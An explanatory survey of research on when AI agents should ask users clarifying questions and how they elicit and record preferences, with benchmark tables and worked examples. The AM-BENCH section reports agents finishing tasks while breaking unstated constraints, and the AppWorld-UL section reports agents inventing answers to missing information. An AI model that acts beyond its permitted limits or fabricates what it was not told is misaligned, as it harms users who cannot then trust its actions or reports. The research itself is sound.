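Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested it on ambiguous factual questions, with a language model simulating the user. The clearest gain was fewer questions and corrections. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B and corrections allowed, REVOIR scored 0.57 out of 1 for correctness and used 3.6 questions and corrections per conversation. A version that aimed for information gain scored 0.58 but used 6.9. REVOIR was also the only method whose combined number of questions and corrections fell when corrections were allowed.

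The second test, a set of simulated cooking tasks called ADAPT, is closer to the hiker's case because each user has hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. With examples of other users to draw on, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions in this setting satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also scored about six points higher than an agent that always asked, so asking more questions doesn't guarantee that more preferences are met.

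More reasoning did not have the same effect. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when the researchers raised its reasoning effort above the low setting. They suggest that the extra reasoning went into composing a better answer based on the model's assumption about what the user meant.

### When in a task to ask

A question that is worth asking at the start of a job can be worthless later, once the agent has built on a wrong assumption. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this by controlling when the answer arrived. They took 84 tasks with a piece of information missing, prevented the agents from asking for it, and inserted it as a casual message from the user after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of steps the same model needed with complete instructions.

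The table shows the proportion of tasks in which an agent succeeded at least once in three attempts. MCP-Atlas tasks are short jobs with software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro tasks are repairs to real code. "Input" means which data to use.

| Missing information | Never told | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Told at start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
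| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

On the short jobs, learning the goal early was nearly as good as having it from the start, but most of the benefit had gone by 30% of the way through. Input information had also lost most of its benefit by then, although Gulati and colleagues describe it as useful until about halfway. In their code-repair results, agents that learned the goal at 90% still did far better than those that never learned it, which contradicts their conclusion that a clarification after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than never asking. A programmer can rewrite a function late in a job, but a job of six steps may leave no room to start again. Each row covers only 18 to 28 combinations of task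 and model, so small differences between columns mean little.

In 300 separate sessions across seven office tasks, agents could ask questions at any point. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 asked most often but completed only 3% of its sessions, compared with 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which suggests that asking often doesn't make up for asking poor questions. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the exact rates are dated.

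The inserted messages were always correct, as if the user had known the answer from the beginning. If the user has yet to form a preference, the best time to ask may be later. On the first day, the hiker can say where the trip is, but can say more about tread after seeing two soles side by side.

### Sharing one person's attention

Many people now run several agents at once and have to answer all of their questions. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model this situation mathematically. Each agent lacks one piece of information. At every step, the agent can search existing records for that information, do work that doesn't depend on it, or queue a question for the person. The person is available only some of the time and answers one question per step. An agent can keep searching after it has asked, and can withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

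In the model, an agent with other work to do can do better by asking its question sooner. If it needs the hiker's shoe size and still has prices to compare, it can ask at once and compare prices while it waits. Searching last year's orders would take time away from the price comparison. An agent with nothing else to do loses less by searching first. In one numerical example, the records have an even chance of containing the answer, and a single extra piece of work raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. The agent behaves optimally in both cases, so a low number of questions is poor evidence that an agent is using someone's time well.

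Wang and colleagues also prove that no method that scores each task's question separately can always put the questions in the right order. In their example, task A is urgent and its answer is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its answer probably isn't. If these are the only tasks, the person should answer A first. If there is also a task C that only the person can resolve, they should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer, leaving the person free for C.

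The exact solution takes too long to compute when there are many tasks, so the paper approximates it by working out how much each pair of tasks delays the other. In 864 simulated cases of three or four tasks, the approximation's average cost was 0.07% higher than that of the best possible policy. It was 18% to 31% lower than that of simple rules, such as always asking, or searching once and then asking. The paper also reports a purchasing exercise with real language-model agents. When the person was rarely available and searching was expensive, the paper's policy cost 11% less than one that ignored the queue, but the exercise covered only ten sets of tasks and the saving varied widely among them.

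A cruder way to protect people's attention is an *interruption budget*, a fixed limit on the number of questions per task. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested limits of one, two and three questions with eight models on customer-service and shopping tasks. The simulated users revealed their preferences only when asked. The researchers scored the burden on the user as one point for each question, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to another if it wasn't worth asking, for instance because the user had already given the answer.

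| Questions allowed | Reduction in burden | Share of the gain from asking that remained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 80% |

Zhang and colleagues also report that agents kept 86% to 94% of the total task score under the budgets. These figures look better than those in the last column because agents that asked nothing already earned much of the score. Limiting agents to one question lost half of the gain from asking.

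Telling the models to ask sparingly reduced the burden by only 16%. The models also differed greatly in how much they gained from each question. On telephone-support tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and scored 5.5 points higher than when it asked none, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and scored 31.9 points higher. It makes sense to set a strict limit for a model that asks poorly and to allow two or three questions for one that asks better.

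Human judgments give the burden measure some support. Two annotators compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions. When they saw a difference, they found the conversation with the higher calculated burden more tiring 75% of the time. Pointless questions seemed to tire them more than long questions.

On the shopping tasks, asking too few useful questions was a bigger problem than asking too many. Each request left out about seven requirements, and agents with no limit on questions still uncovered only 31% of them. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that checked each question against a memory of the conversation before asking it. This cut the burden by a further 13%, but on the shopping tasks the check sometimes mistook options on a product page for the shopper's stated preferences. For example, an assistant might read "deep lugs" in a description of boots and conclude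 that it no longer needed to ask whether the shopper wanted them.

### Clarifying, reporting a dead end and confirming

So far, asking has meant finding out which of several things the user wants. An agent also needs to speak up when it can't do what the user asked, and before it does something costly. Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *AppWorld-UL*, test all three in 516 tasks set in simulated versions of everyday apps such as Amazon and Spotify. One of their examples is a request to return a shirt and buy it in a larger size:

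- **Clarifying.** The user has bought two shirts recently, so the agent has to ask which one to return.
- **Reporting that the goal is infeasible.** The larger size is out of stock, so the agent has to say so and find out what the user would like instead.
- **Confirming.** The agent knows which shirt to buy, but the price has gone up, so it has to get approval before paying.

When the goal is infeasible, no action in the original plan has a high utility, and the agent needs a new goal from the user. The agent should ask for confirmation when it is fairly sure what the user wants but a mistake would be serious. In the boot example, the assistant could order without asking once it was 81% sure. If the boots cost a month's rent and the shop took no returns, an unwanted order might be worth −4 instead of 0, and the assistant would need to be about 97% sure.

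The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded and asked everything it needed to in 50% of the clarifying tasks, 62% of the infeasible ones and 61% of those requiring confirmation. It did so in 36% of the tasks that combined two or three of these types. Agents asked for all the necessary information in the tasks they completed, but for only about 40% of it in the tasks they failed. In some failed tasks, the agent missed the problem. In others, it recognised the problem but invented an answer, asked too vaguely to get a useful reply, or got a good reply and then forgot the original instructions.

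In many of the confirmation tasks, the need to confirm is easier to recognise than in real ones, because the user has said in advance when to check, for example if the price rises. The hiker hasn't done this, so the assistant would have to judge for itself that a non-refundable purchase needs confirmation.

### What agents do when something is missing

In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do with incomplete instructions when nobody prompts them to ask. They took 48 practical computer tasks and made the goal, context or constraints of each ambiguous or missing. Context includes which files to use, and constraints cover what the agent may touch and what needs approval. They ran five models in four harnesses (the programs that give a model its tools and manage its working memory), for 20,160 runs in total.

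| Instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

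Without a clear goal, agents usually failed to finish, which the user would at least notice. Without the constraints, they finished as often as before, but they broke the unstated rules every time they finished. A score of zero is a little harsh, since an agent can hardly obey a rule it has never seen. But the same problem arises when a person forgets to state a rule, and the finished work looks fine. For example, the hiker's assistant might deliver excellent boots but charge them to an employer's card.

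Agents seldom asked questions when their instructions were incomplete. They did so in about 9% to 11% of these runs in three of the harnesses, and in 27% in the fourth, NullClaw. The choice of harness affected this rate more than the choice of model did, so changing the surrounding software may be as good a way as any other to encourage questions.

Nobody replied to the requests, and some of the unfinished runs were agents sensibly waiting for an answer. Huang and colleagues estimated what replies would have achieved by substituting results from the same agent when it had complete instructions. The success rate rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when goals were missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when constraints were missing, because agents rarely asked when nothing seemed to be missing. Better answers can't solve that problem, so an assistant needs some other reason to check, such as being about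 to spend money.

### When the user cannot answer

Nearly all of these methods assume that the user can answer. Dong and colleagues' program predicts the reply of someone who already wants something specific. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues explicitly assume that users answer questions, and Wang and colleagues explicitly assume that the answers are correct. In AppWorld-UL and the tests of interruption budgets, researchers wrote down the missing information beforehand and gave it to the simulated user. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues report that REVOIR still performs well when the simulated user is inattentive, but that user still has a fixed intent.

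Expecting a reliable answer does no harm when the assistant asks about the hiker's budget, but it makes asking about tread depth look much better than it is. Under the earlier illustrative utilities, if there is a 75% chance that the deep-lugged boots are right for the hiker, an assistant that expects a reliable answer values asking at 0.80 and ordering at 0.75, so it asks. If the hiker can barely answer, asking is worth only about 0.53, and the assistant has passed up the better option to ask a question that confuses the hiker. It may then treat "medium, I suppose" as strong evidence of a preference that doesn't exist and decide that it needn't ask anything else.

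AppWorld-UL gives a rough idea of how much agents depend on users' answers. GPT-5.5 completed 78.1% of the tasks when it had all the user's information at the start, and 12.8% when the simulated user refused to reveal any. These users had the answers and withheld them, but an agent would lack the same information if its user didn't know the answers.

An assistant could allow for this by including "I don't know" and "whatever you think" among the replies it predicts. Asking about lugs would then be worth less than asking something the hiker can answer, such as whether the route is muddy. If no such question is left, the assistant can show the hiker two different soles or take a step that is easy to undo.

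The assistant can also wait. In one AppWorld-UL task, the user's brother has sent money for some shopping, and the amount doesn't match the list. The user can't explain this either, so they check with the brother and learn that he forgot to mention a paper shredder. If the hiker will choose a route tomorrow for a trip a month away, the assistant loses almost nothing by waiting until then to ask about mud. The utility of Horvitz's "do nothing" doesn't include what the user might learn in the meantime. In the model of shared attention, agents wait for the person to be free, but the person already knows the answer.

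## Choosing questions and recording the answers

Once an assistant decides to ask, it has to pick a question, interpret the answer and store the result in a form it can use later. How well it does this depends on how it represents what it doesn't yet know about the user.

### Representing what the user might want

One approach gives each option a list of features and each user a list of weights, which are numbers for how much each feature matters to that user. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to learn which news articles people want to read. An option x has a score, written θ · φ(x), which is the sum of its features φ(x), each multiplied by the user's weight for it in θ. Since the system doesn't know the weights, it keeps a probability distribution over them.

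It also needs a model of how people choose. Handa and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model from 1952, in which the probability of choosing option a over option b is

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d = θ · φ(a) − θ · φ(b)

If the user likes the two equally, d is zero and the probability is 50%. It approaches 100% as a pulls ahead.

Suppose the assistant has two equally likely guesses about the hiker. Lightness has a weight of 1 in both, but ankle support has a weight of 2 in the first and 0 in the second. The assistant shows the hiker a high boot, which supports the ankle, and a low shoe, which is light. The hiker picks the boot with probability 73% under the first guess and 27% under the second. If the hiker picks the boot, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each guess by the probability of that choice under that guess, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The first guess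 rises from 50% to 73%. It stays below 100% because the hiker may have picked the boot for some other reason.

Weights work only for features that somebody has listed. *Open-Universe Assistance Games* describes GOOD (Goals from Open-ended Dialogue), a method that keeps a probability distribution over goals written in ordinary language. It extracts possible goals from the conversation, has a language model play users with different intents, and uses the model's responses to judge how likely each goal is. For example, the assistant might give 60% to "boots that protect the ankles under a heavy pack" and 40% to "the cheapest pair that will last a week". The hiker then says, "I'll probably only wear them once." If a user with the first goal would say this 10% of the time and a user with the second 50% of the time, the probability of the second goal rises to 77%.

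In simulated grocery shopping and household tasks, both human and language-model judges preferred GOOD to a version that didn't track goals explicitly. The users were synthetic, so they had goals from the start. The method can pick up a goal that no designer thought of, but its probabilities are only as accurate as the language model's predictions of what a person with a given goal would say.

### Expected information gain

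A standard measure of uncertainty is *entropy*, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over everything the user might want. Its unit is the bit. Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 1 bit, four have 2 bits and eight have 3. The *expected information gain* of a question is the expected fall in entropy from learning the answer:

EIG(q) = H(now) − Σ P(y) × H(after y)

Here y stands for a possible answer, as in the formula for the value of information.

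Suppose the hiker may prefer a high or a low collar, brown or black leather, and round or flat laces. The three preferences are independent and each option is equally likely, so there are eight combinations and 3 bits of entropy. The shop has two pairs left in the hiker's size, one high and one low, both brown with round laces. The pair with the right collar is worth 1 to the hiker and the other is worth 0. A reliable answer to a question about any one preference rules out half of the combinations.

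| Question | Expected information gain | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| High or low collar? | 1 bit | 0.5 |
| Brown or black? | 1 bit | 0 |
| Round or flat laces? | 1 bit | 0 |

Without asking, the assistant has a 50% chance of choosing the right pair. Knowing the collar raises this to 100%, and knowing the colour or the laces leaves it unchanged. An assistant that chooses questions by information gain and breaks ties at random will start with a useless question two times out of three.

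Information gain is still a sensible guide when the system doesn't know which decisions are coming. A news service will recommend thousands of articles to the same reader, so almost anything it learns about their interests will probably be useful eventually. When the assistant is helping someone choose a single pair of boots, it should use the value of information instead.

Both measures fall if the user may not know the answer. If the hiker says "I don't know" to the collar question 40% of the time, regardless of which collar would suit them, the expected gain drops to 0.6 bits and the value to 0.3. The drop is larger for lug depth. Suppose half of all hikers would want deep lugs if they understood them, but only one in five can answer the question. Asking about lugs then yields 0.2 bits. Every hiker can say whether the route is muddy, and if 90% of those on muddy routes and 10% of those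 on dry ones would want deep lugs, asking about the route yields 0.53 bits about lugs, more than twice as much as asking about them directly.

These figures apply only if hikers admit it when they don't know. If the four in five who can't answer pick "deep" or "shallow" at random instead, the lug question yields only 0.03 bits, because the assistant can't tell the guesses from the real answers. Offering "I don't know" as a reply therefore makes the question much more informative, provided people use it.

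### Letting a language model write the questions

The simplest way to get a question from a language model is to tell it to write one. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, named this approach generative active task elicitation (GATE), and later researchers have built on it. They wanted to minimise the expected value of

α × C(s) + β × A(f, f̂(s))

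where s is everything the user has told the system and C is the time or effort that took. A measures how far the model's predictions f̂ differ from the user's own judgements f, and α and β set how much each part counts. GATE doesn't calculate this when it chooses a question. The researchers instead gave everyone five minutes and compared how well the model could then predict their judgements.

They had GPT-4 ask three types of question:

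- **Examples to judge.** The model invents a case, such as an article on fusion cooking, and asks whether the user would read it.
- **Yes/no questions.** It asks, for instance, whether the user enjoys articles about health.
- **Open-ended questions.** It asks what the user's hobbies are and why they appeal.

Each of the 388 participants worked in one of three domains: choosing online articles, judging when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or deciding which strings of text look like valid email addresses. Some answered GPT-4's questions, while others spent up to five minutes writing a description of their preferences. In the article domain, two further groups rated real articles. Everyone then judged a set of test cases. The main score was the probability that GPT-4 assigned to each person's actual answers, with extra credit for improving early.

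The later conference version, *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), reports these results:

| Domain | Compared with asking nothing | Compared with a written prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | All three types reliably better | Open-ended questions reliably better |
| Stealing bread | All three types reliably better | No reliable difference |
| Email addresses | Only examples reliably better | Open-ended questions reliably better |

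The email result is less impressive than it looks, because written prompts in that domain did slightly worse than no information at all. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". Yes/no questions scored above written prompts in all three domains, though the difference was not reliable in the domain about stealing bread. In the 2023 version's count, GATE beat written prompts in seven of ten comparisons on the main score and in six of ten without the credit for speed.

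After the full five minutes, many of the differences were no longer statistically reliable. GATE seems to learn quickly and then level off, so a few questions may give most of the benefit. The results also depend on the model used to interpret the answers. When Li and colleagues gave the same transcripts to GPT-4o, open-ended questions fell behind on email addresses, apparently because GPT-4o relied more on careless answers.

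People overestimated how fully they had described their preferences. In the article domain, they rated how well they had covered them at 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the test cases and 3.9 afterwards. The students in Bond and colleagues' study similarly overestimated how complete their lists of objectives were.

GATE's users could take little initiative in the dialogue. The researchers instructed them not to ask the chatbot anything, and had dropped an early version with free conversation because the model rambled or lost track of the task. In a trial with Mixtral, an open-weight model, a user mentioned post-apocalyptic fiction and got more than ten questions about it. When the user asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral's next question was about running as preparation for emergencies, including post-apocalyptic ones.

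### Adding a calculation to the language model

Handa and colleagues built a system called OPEN, in which a language model handles the wording and a separate program keeps track of the weights:

1. GPT-4 lists ten features that might matter, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them.
2. The program sets a starting distribution for each weight. It is centred on zero and wider for features that GPT-4 ranked higher.
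3. The program considers every comparison between two options with two features each, 990 in all, and picks the one with the highest expected information gain.
4. GPT-4 turns that comparison into a question and writes a sample article for each option.
5. The program updates the weights with Bayes' rule. The exact calculation is too hard, so it keeps a large sample of possible users and favours those who would have given the same answer.

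In the test, people answered questions for five minutes and then chose one article from each of 15 pairs from the *New York Times*. Between 39 and 48 people tried each of six combinations of question-writer and predictor, and OPEN's accuracy improved the most over the session. Predictions were worse when GPT-4 made them from OPEN's questions and answers, and also when GPT-4 wrote the comparisons and OPEN's program made the predictions. The wording mattered too, since people who saw the raw feature lists were much worse at conveying what they liked.

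However, when GPT-4 made the predictions, its own open-ended questions worked far better than comparisons of either kind. OPEN's program can't read free-form answers, so OPEN never combined the best question type with the best predictor. OPEN also can't learn about features beyond its ten. A hiker who answers an open-ended question with "I had frostbite once" tells the assistant something that a choice between two boots might never reveal.

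Participants also ranked the ten features themselves, but their rankings predicted their choices less well than OPEN's learned weights did. A ranking that puts ankle support first and price second doesn't show whether the hiker would pay $40 more for ankle support.

Other researchers train the model to ask better questions. Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, started with complete written profiles of people's taste in films. Google's Gemini 2.0 sorted the facts in each profile from general to specific and wrote a question for each. The researchers then removed the facts one at a time, the most specific first, until the profile was empty. Each removal gave them a training example that paired the partial profile with the question that would recover the missing fact. They trained Gemma, a small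 open-weight model, to produce the question from the partial profile. It learned to ask about genre and era first, and about special effects and atmosphere later.

In the test, Gemma could ask a simulated user up to ten questions, and the researchers compared the rebuilt profile with the original. Training raised ROUGE, a measure of shared wording, from 0.40 to 0.68 and BLEU, a similar measure, from 0.28 to 0.49. Some of this gain may come from learning what these profiles contain, since the training questions came from profiles of the same kind.

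When the simulated user couldn't find an answer in the profile, the system recorded "No Preference". Sometimes the answer was there and the simulator had missed it. With real people, the same entry would cover someone who doesn't mind, someone who doesn't know yet and someone who misunderstood the question, although only not minding is a reason to stop asking.

A language model can also use its uncertainty to choose questions, if its estimates of that uncertainty are accurate enough. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (Wang et al., 2025) trains a model to predict answers it hasn't seen, then simulates possible replies to find questions that reduce the model's uncertainty. The paper demonstrates the method on opinion polls and student assessments.

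### Questioning a new user

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CAPE, a system that uses data about other people to infer the preferences of a new user it has no data on. CAPE first learns from complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. With a new user, it asks the question that should reveal most about the rest of the profile, updates its estimates and fills in the preferences it never asked about.

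CAPE asks users about their preferences for how an assistant should answer, for example formally or with jokes. One task is to explain why someone might walk to work instead of driving. A user who strongly dislikes a conversational tone gets a second question about formal definitions, while one who likes it gets a question about humour. On each task, CAPE could ask about five of 15 possible preferences, and the average user cared about only two to four.

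Bose and colleagues scored the final responses on a scale where 0 is a response written with no information about the user's preferences and 100 is one written with the user's full profile. They compared CAPE with two versions of the language model Llama-3.1-8B, one told to ask informative questions and one trained to ask them by reinforcement learning. They also tried using the average person's profile for every user, without asking anything.

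| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, told to ask | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 |
| Llama, trained to ask | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 |
| Average profile, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
| CAPE | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |

CAPE averages 80.8 and the trained Llama 68.5, although CAPE has about 12,000 parameters and Llama has 8 billion. But five well-chosen questions add only four to six points to what the system could achieve by asking nothing and using the average profile. The trained Llama beats the average profile only in mathematics.

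Choosing the questions carefully matters less than knowing how preferences go together. With five questions, CAPE closed 24% of the remaining gap to a perfect score, and a version that picked its questions at random closed 21%. Careful selection saved about one question per user. Without the learned connections between preferences, asking more questions barely improved on the average profile.

Inferring a user's missing preferences from other people's is risky if the user has not formed those preferences yet. If most people who want high boots also want deep lugs, a system like CAPE will predict deep lugs for the hiker, who has never heard of them. That is a reasonable first guess, but it is based on what other hikers want. Bose and colleagues tested CAPE only with simulated users, and they exclude helping people form preferences they haven't considered yet.

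### Asking about values

People tend to answer questions about divisive subjects with an opinion, which is little help to an assistant that has to respond to someone in different circumstances. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, had a chatbot interview people about how ChatGPT should respond to difficult requests. The chatbot starts with the person's opinion and asks questions to find out what they would pay attention to in order to choose well in that situation. For example, someone who begins with "tell her not to have the abortion" might, after a few questions, talk about whether the woman has anyone she trusts to discuss it with. The chatbot summarizes the answers in a "values card", which describes the value and lists what to pay attention to.

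Participants also judged whether somebody who moved from one card's value to another's would become wiser. The researchers combined these judgements into a "moral graph" that shows which values people consider wiser in which situations. They tried the process with a representative sample of 500 Americans, using three deliberately divisive requests, including one for advice about abortion. Afterwards, 89.1% felt the process had represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if others had not judged their value the wisest.

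These ratings show that people liked the process, but not that the cards describe what they attended to before the interview. The chatbot chose the follow-up questions and the wording, and experiments on choice blindness suggest that people often accept a plausible account of their own reasons. Comparing each card with the person's later choices would be a stronger test.

The method would suit the hiker quite well. "I want high boots" describes one feature, while "I look out for anything that could leave me stuck two days from a road" also applies to soles and stitching, which the hiker may know nothing about. Taylor's librarians asked about motives for much the same reason.

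### Keeping a record the user can correct

*InterQuest* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a search assistant that stores what it learns in plain sentences. The user can find a mistake in these without rereading the whole conversation, and most people will understand them better than a list of weights. Each entry has a content, such as "cares about battery life", and a scope, such as "electronics that don't plug in". A language model gives each part a confidence between 0 and 1, based partly on how many past searches support it.

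InterQuest multiplies the two confidences to get p, the probability that the entry is valid. It then asks about the entry with the highest entropy among those that apply to the current search. An entry with a confidence of 0.9 for content and 0.55 for scope has a p of about 0.5 and an entropy of almost 1 bit. One with 0.95 for both has a p of 0.9 and an entropy of 0.46 bits, so InterQuest would ask about the first. InterQuest explains why it is asking and offers a few answers, with space to add details. For example, it told one participant that they had worried about hygiene in buffets and in traditional Cantonese restaurants, and asked if they cared about it in all restaurants.

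Eighteen people used InterQuest and two simpler systems to look for products, restaurants or group tours. One of the simpler systems kept the same kind of record but chose its questions by fixed rules. At the end, participants marked 87.5% of InterQuest's entries as correct, compared with 57.6% of the rule-based system's. InterQuest recorded 6 entries that were too narrow and 8 that were too broad, compared with 26 and 15 for the rule-based system. The gap may be somewhat inflated, because people are likely to mark an entry as correct if they have just confirmed it.

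Participants disagreed about whether the questions helped with their current search. Some preferred direct questions about the item they were looking for, while others valued corrections that would improve later searches. Some also learned about their own needs. One had not thought about ergonomic chairs until they came up in the conversation.

A record can also show what the assistant is doing about each goal. *OnGoal* (Coscia, Guo and colleagues, 2025) adds this to an ordinary chat window. A language model infers goals from the user's messages, merges them with earlier ones and checks each new response against them. Symbols in the chat show how the response dealt with each goal, and the user can open an explanation with examples from the text. A side panel shows progress over the whole conversation. These displays can help the user notice when the assistant has misread a request, dropped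 an old one or is trying to satisfy two that conflict.

Twenty people worked on writing tasks using either OnGoal or the same kind of chat window without goal tracking. Those using OnGoal spent less time and effort reaching their goals, and they tried new ways of phrasing requests when the model misunderstood them. Coscia and colleagues designed OnGoal for conversations that the user leads, so it tracks goals the user has already expressed in some form.

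InterQuest records how confident it is in an entry, but an assistant also needs to record where the entry came from. The hiker's record might look like this:

| Entry | Source | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Spend up to $150 | The hiker said so | Use it |
| Support the ankles | The hiker agreed after seeing two boots | Use it and mention it with the recommendation |
| Deep lugs | The assistant inferred it from a muddy route | Check before paying |
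| Grip in mud or comfort on hard track | The hiker said "I don't know" | Leave it open |

The hiker can correct the first three rows straight away. The fourth should stay empty until the hiker has seen or learned enough to decide. If the assistant fills it with "no preference" or the average hiker's choice, it will have no reason to return to the question.

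## Using examples and explanations when the user cannot answer

If a hiker shopping for boots answers a question about tread depth with "I don't know", rewording the question won't help much, because the hiker has nothing to base an answer on. The assistant can instead show a few boots or explain what lugs do, then let the hiker respond to that.

### How example-critiquing works

In *example-critiquing*, a system shows concrete options and the user says what is wrong or right with them. Viappiani, Faltings and Pu (2006), in *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions*, describe a version with a repeating cycle:

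1. The user states whatever preferences come to mind, even if there is only one.
2. The system shows the options that fit best.
3. The user criticises an option, for instance for being too far from the university.
4. The system adds the criticism to a model of the user's preferences and shows the best options again.

The cycle ends when the user doesn't expect to find a better option. Users choose what to criticise and in what order, so they never have to answer a question about a feature they have no opinion on.

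Each criticism enters the model as a *soft constraint*, a function that gives an option a penalty according to how badly it violates the preference. If someone wants a flat of at least 30 square metres and could tolerate slightly less, the penalty for a flat of x square metres might be:

- 0 if x is 30 or more
- 0.2 × (30 − x) if x is between 25 and 30
- 1 if x is below 25

A flat of 28 square metres gets a penalty of 0.4. The system adds up the penalties from all the constraints and shows the options with the lowest totals. An ordinary website filter would hide the 28-metre flat, even if it were cheap and next door to the university. The penalties are approximate, since most people can't put exact numbers on their preferences. Showing several of the best options makes up for this by letting the user pick the right one, but it works less well as the number of preferences grows.

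Viappiani and colleagues illustrate the cycle with a student choosing among seven flats. She says only that she wants a low rent, though she would also like an unfurnished place less than ten minutes from the university. She would choose Flat 4 if she knew all her preferences and had looked at every flat.

The penalties in the last three columns are illustrative. Rent adds from 0 for the cheapest flat to 1 for the most expensive, furniture adds 1, and each minute beyond ten adds 0.1, up to 1.

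| Flat | Rent (francs) | Type | Minutes away | Furnished | Rent only | Rent and furniture | Rent, furniture and distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | Room | 17 | Yes | 0 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 500 | Room | 32 | Yes | 0.25 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 600 | Apartment | 14 | No | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 600 | Studio | 5 | No | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 650 | Apartment | 32 | No | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1.63 |
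| 6 | 700 | Studio | 2 | Yes | 0.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 7 | 800 | Apartment | 7 | No | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The system first shows flat 1, and the student objects to the furniture. Flats 3 and 4 now tie for the lowest penalty. If the system shows her flat 3, she objects that it is too far away, and flat 4 then has the lowest penalty.

Some example-critiquing systems keep no model of past criticisms. They look for the option most similar to the current one that fixes the latest complaint. When the student objects to the furniture in flat 1, such a system shows her flat 3, which is unfurnished. When she objects to the distance, it shows her flat 7, which is also unfurnished. When she says flat 7 is too expensive, it returns to flat 3. She can alternate between flats 3 and 7 indefinitely without seeing flat 4.

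This loop depends on how the system measures similarity. A system that gave more weight to rent than to type would have found flat 4, which has the same rent as flat 3. But any system that forgets earlier criticisms can get caught in a similar loop. A chat assistant can refer to the whole conversation, but some of the agents in AppWorld-UL still forgot their original instructions after getting a good answer to a question.

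### Questions that come too early

Suppose the system had started by asking the student whether she wanted a room, a studio or an apartment. She has no preference, but she wants an unfurnished place and thinks an apartment is the most likely to be unfurnished, so she says "apartment". Keeney calls this a *means objective*, something a person asks for because they believe it will get them what they really want.

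The student's belief is reasonable, since all three apartments on the list are unfurnished. But if the system takes her answer literally and adds 1 to the penalty of every room and studio, flat 4 goes from 0.5 to 1.5, and flat 3 has the lowest penalty, at 0.9. If the system also treats ten minutes as a strict limit, with a penalty of 1 for any flat beyond it, flat 3 rises to 1.5 as well. Flat 7 then has the lowest penalty, although it costs 200 francs more than flat 4 and its only advantage is its type of accommodation, which she never cared about.

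*Evaluating Example-based Search Tools* (Pu and Kumar, 2004) gives another example. A traveller who lives near Geneva has to be in Frankfurt by three in the afternoon. A booking system asks for a departure time first, and the traveller, who doesn't know the timetable, guesses nine in the morning. This rules out a non-stop flight that leaves at noon and arrives in time. The traveller could have answered a question about the arrival time.

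A stand-in can be harder to detect than a guess such as "medium", because the user has a real reason for it. A hiker who insists on leather boots may only want dry feet. If the assistant asks why, it can also consider waterproof synthetic boots. Some preferences only become relevant once the user sees what is available. Pu and Kumar point out that few travellers have a view on where to change planes until they learn that every available flight has a stopover.

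Professionals can find early questions difficult too. In *Rethinking the UI of GenUI* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026), 24 product managers and designers tried two AI tools for designing app screens. One tool began with a form about the intended user, the goal and the tasks. Ten participants found it hard to start this way or felt unready to, and one did "not want to think about these things before visualizing something". Others said the form made them think harder about the problem, and ratings of the two input methods did not differ reliably. Still, 19 of the 24 preferred to start with a free-form description.

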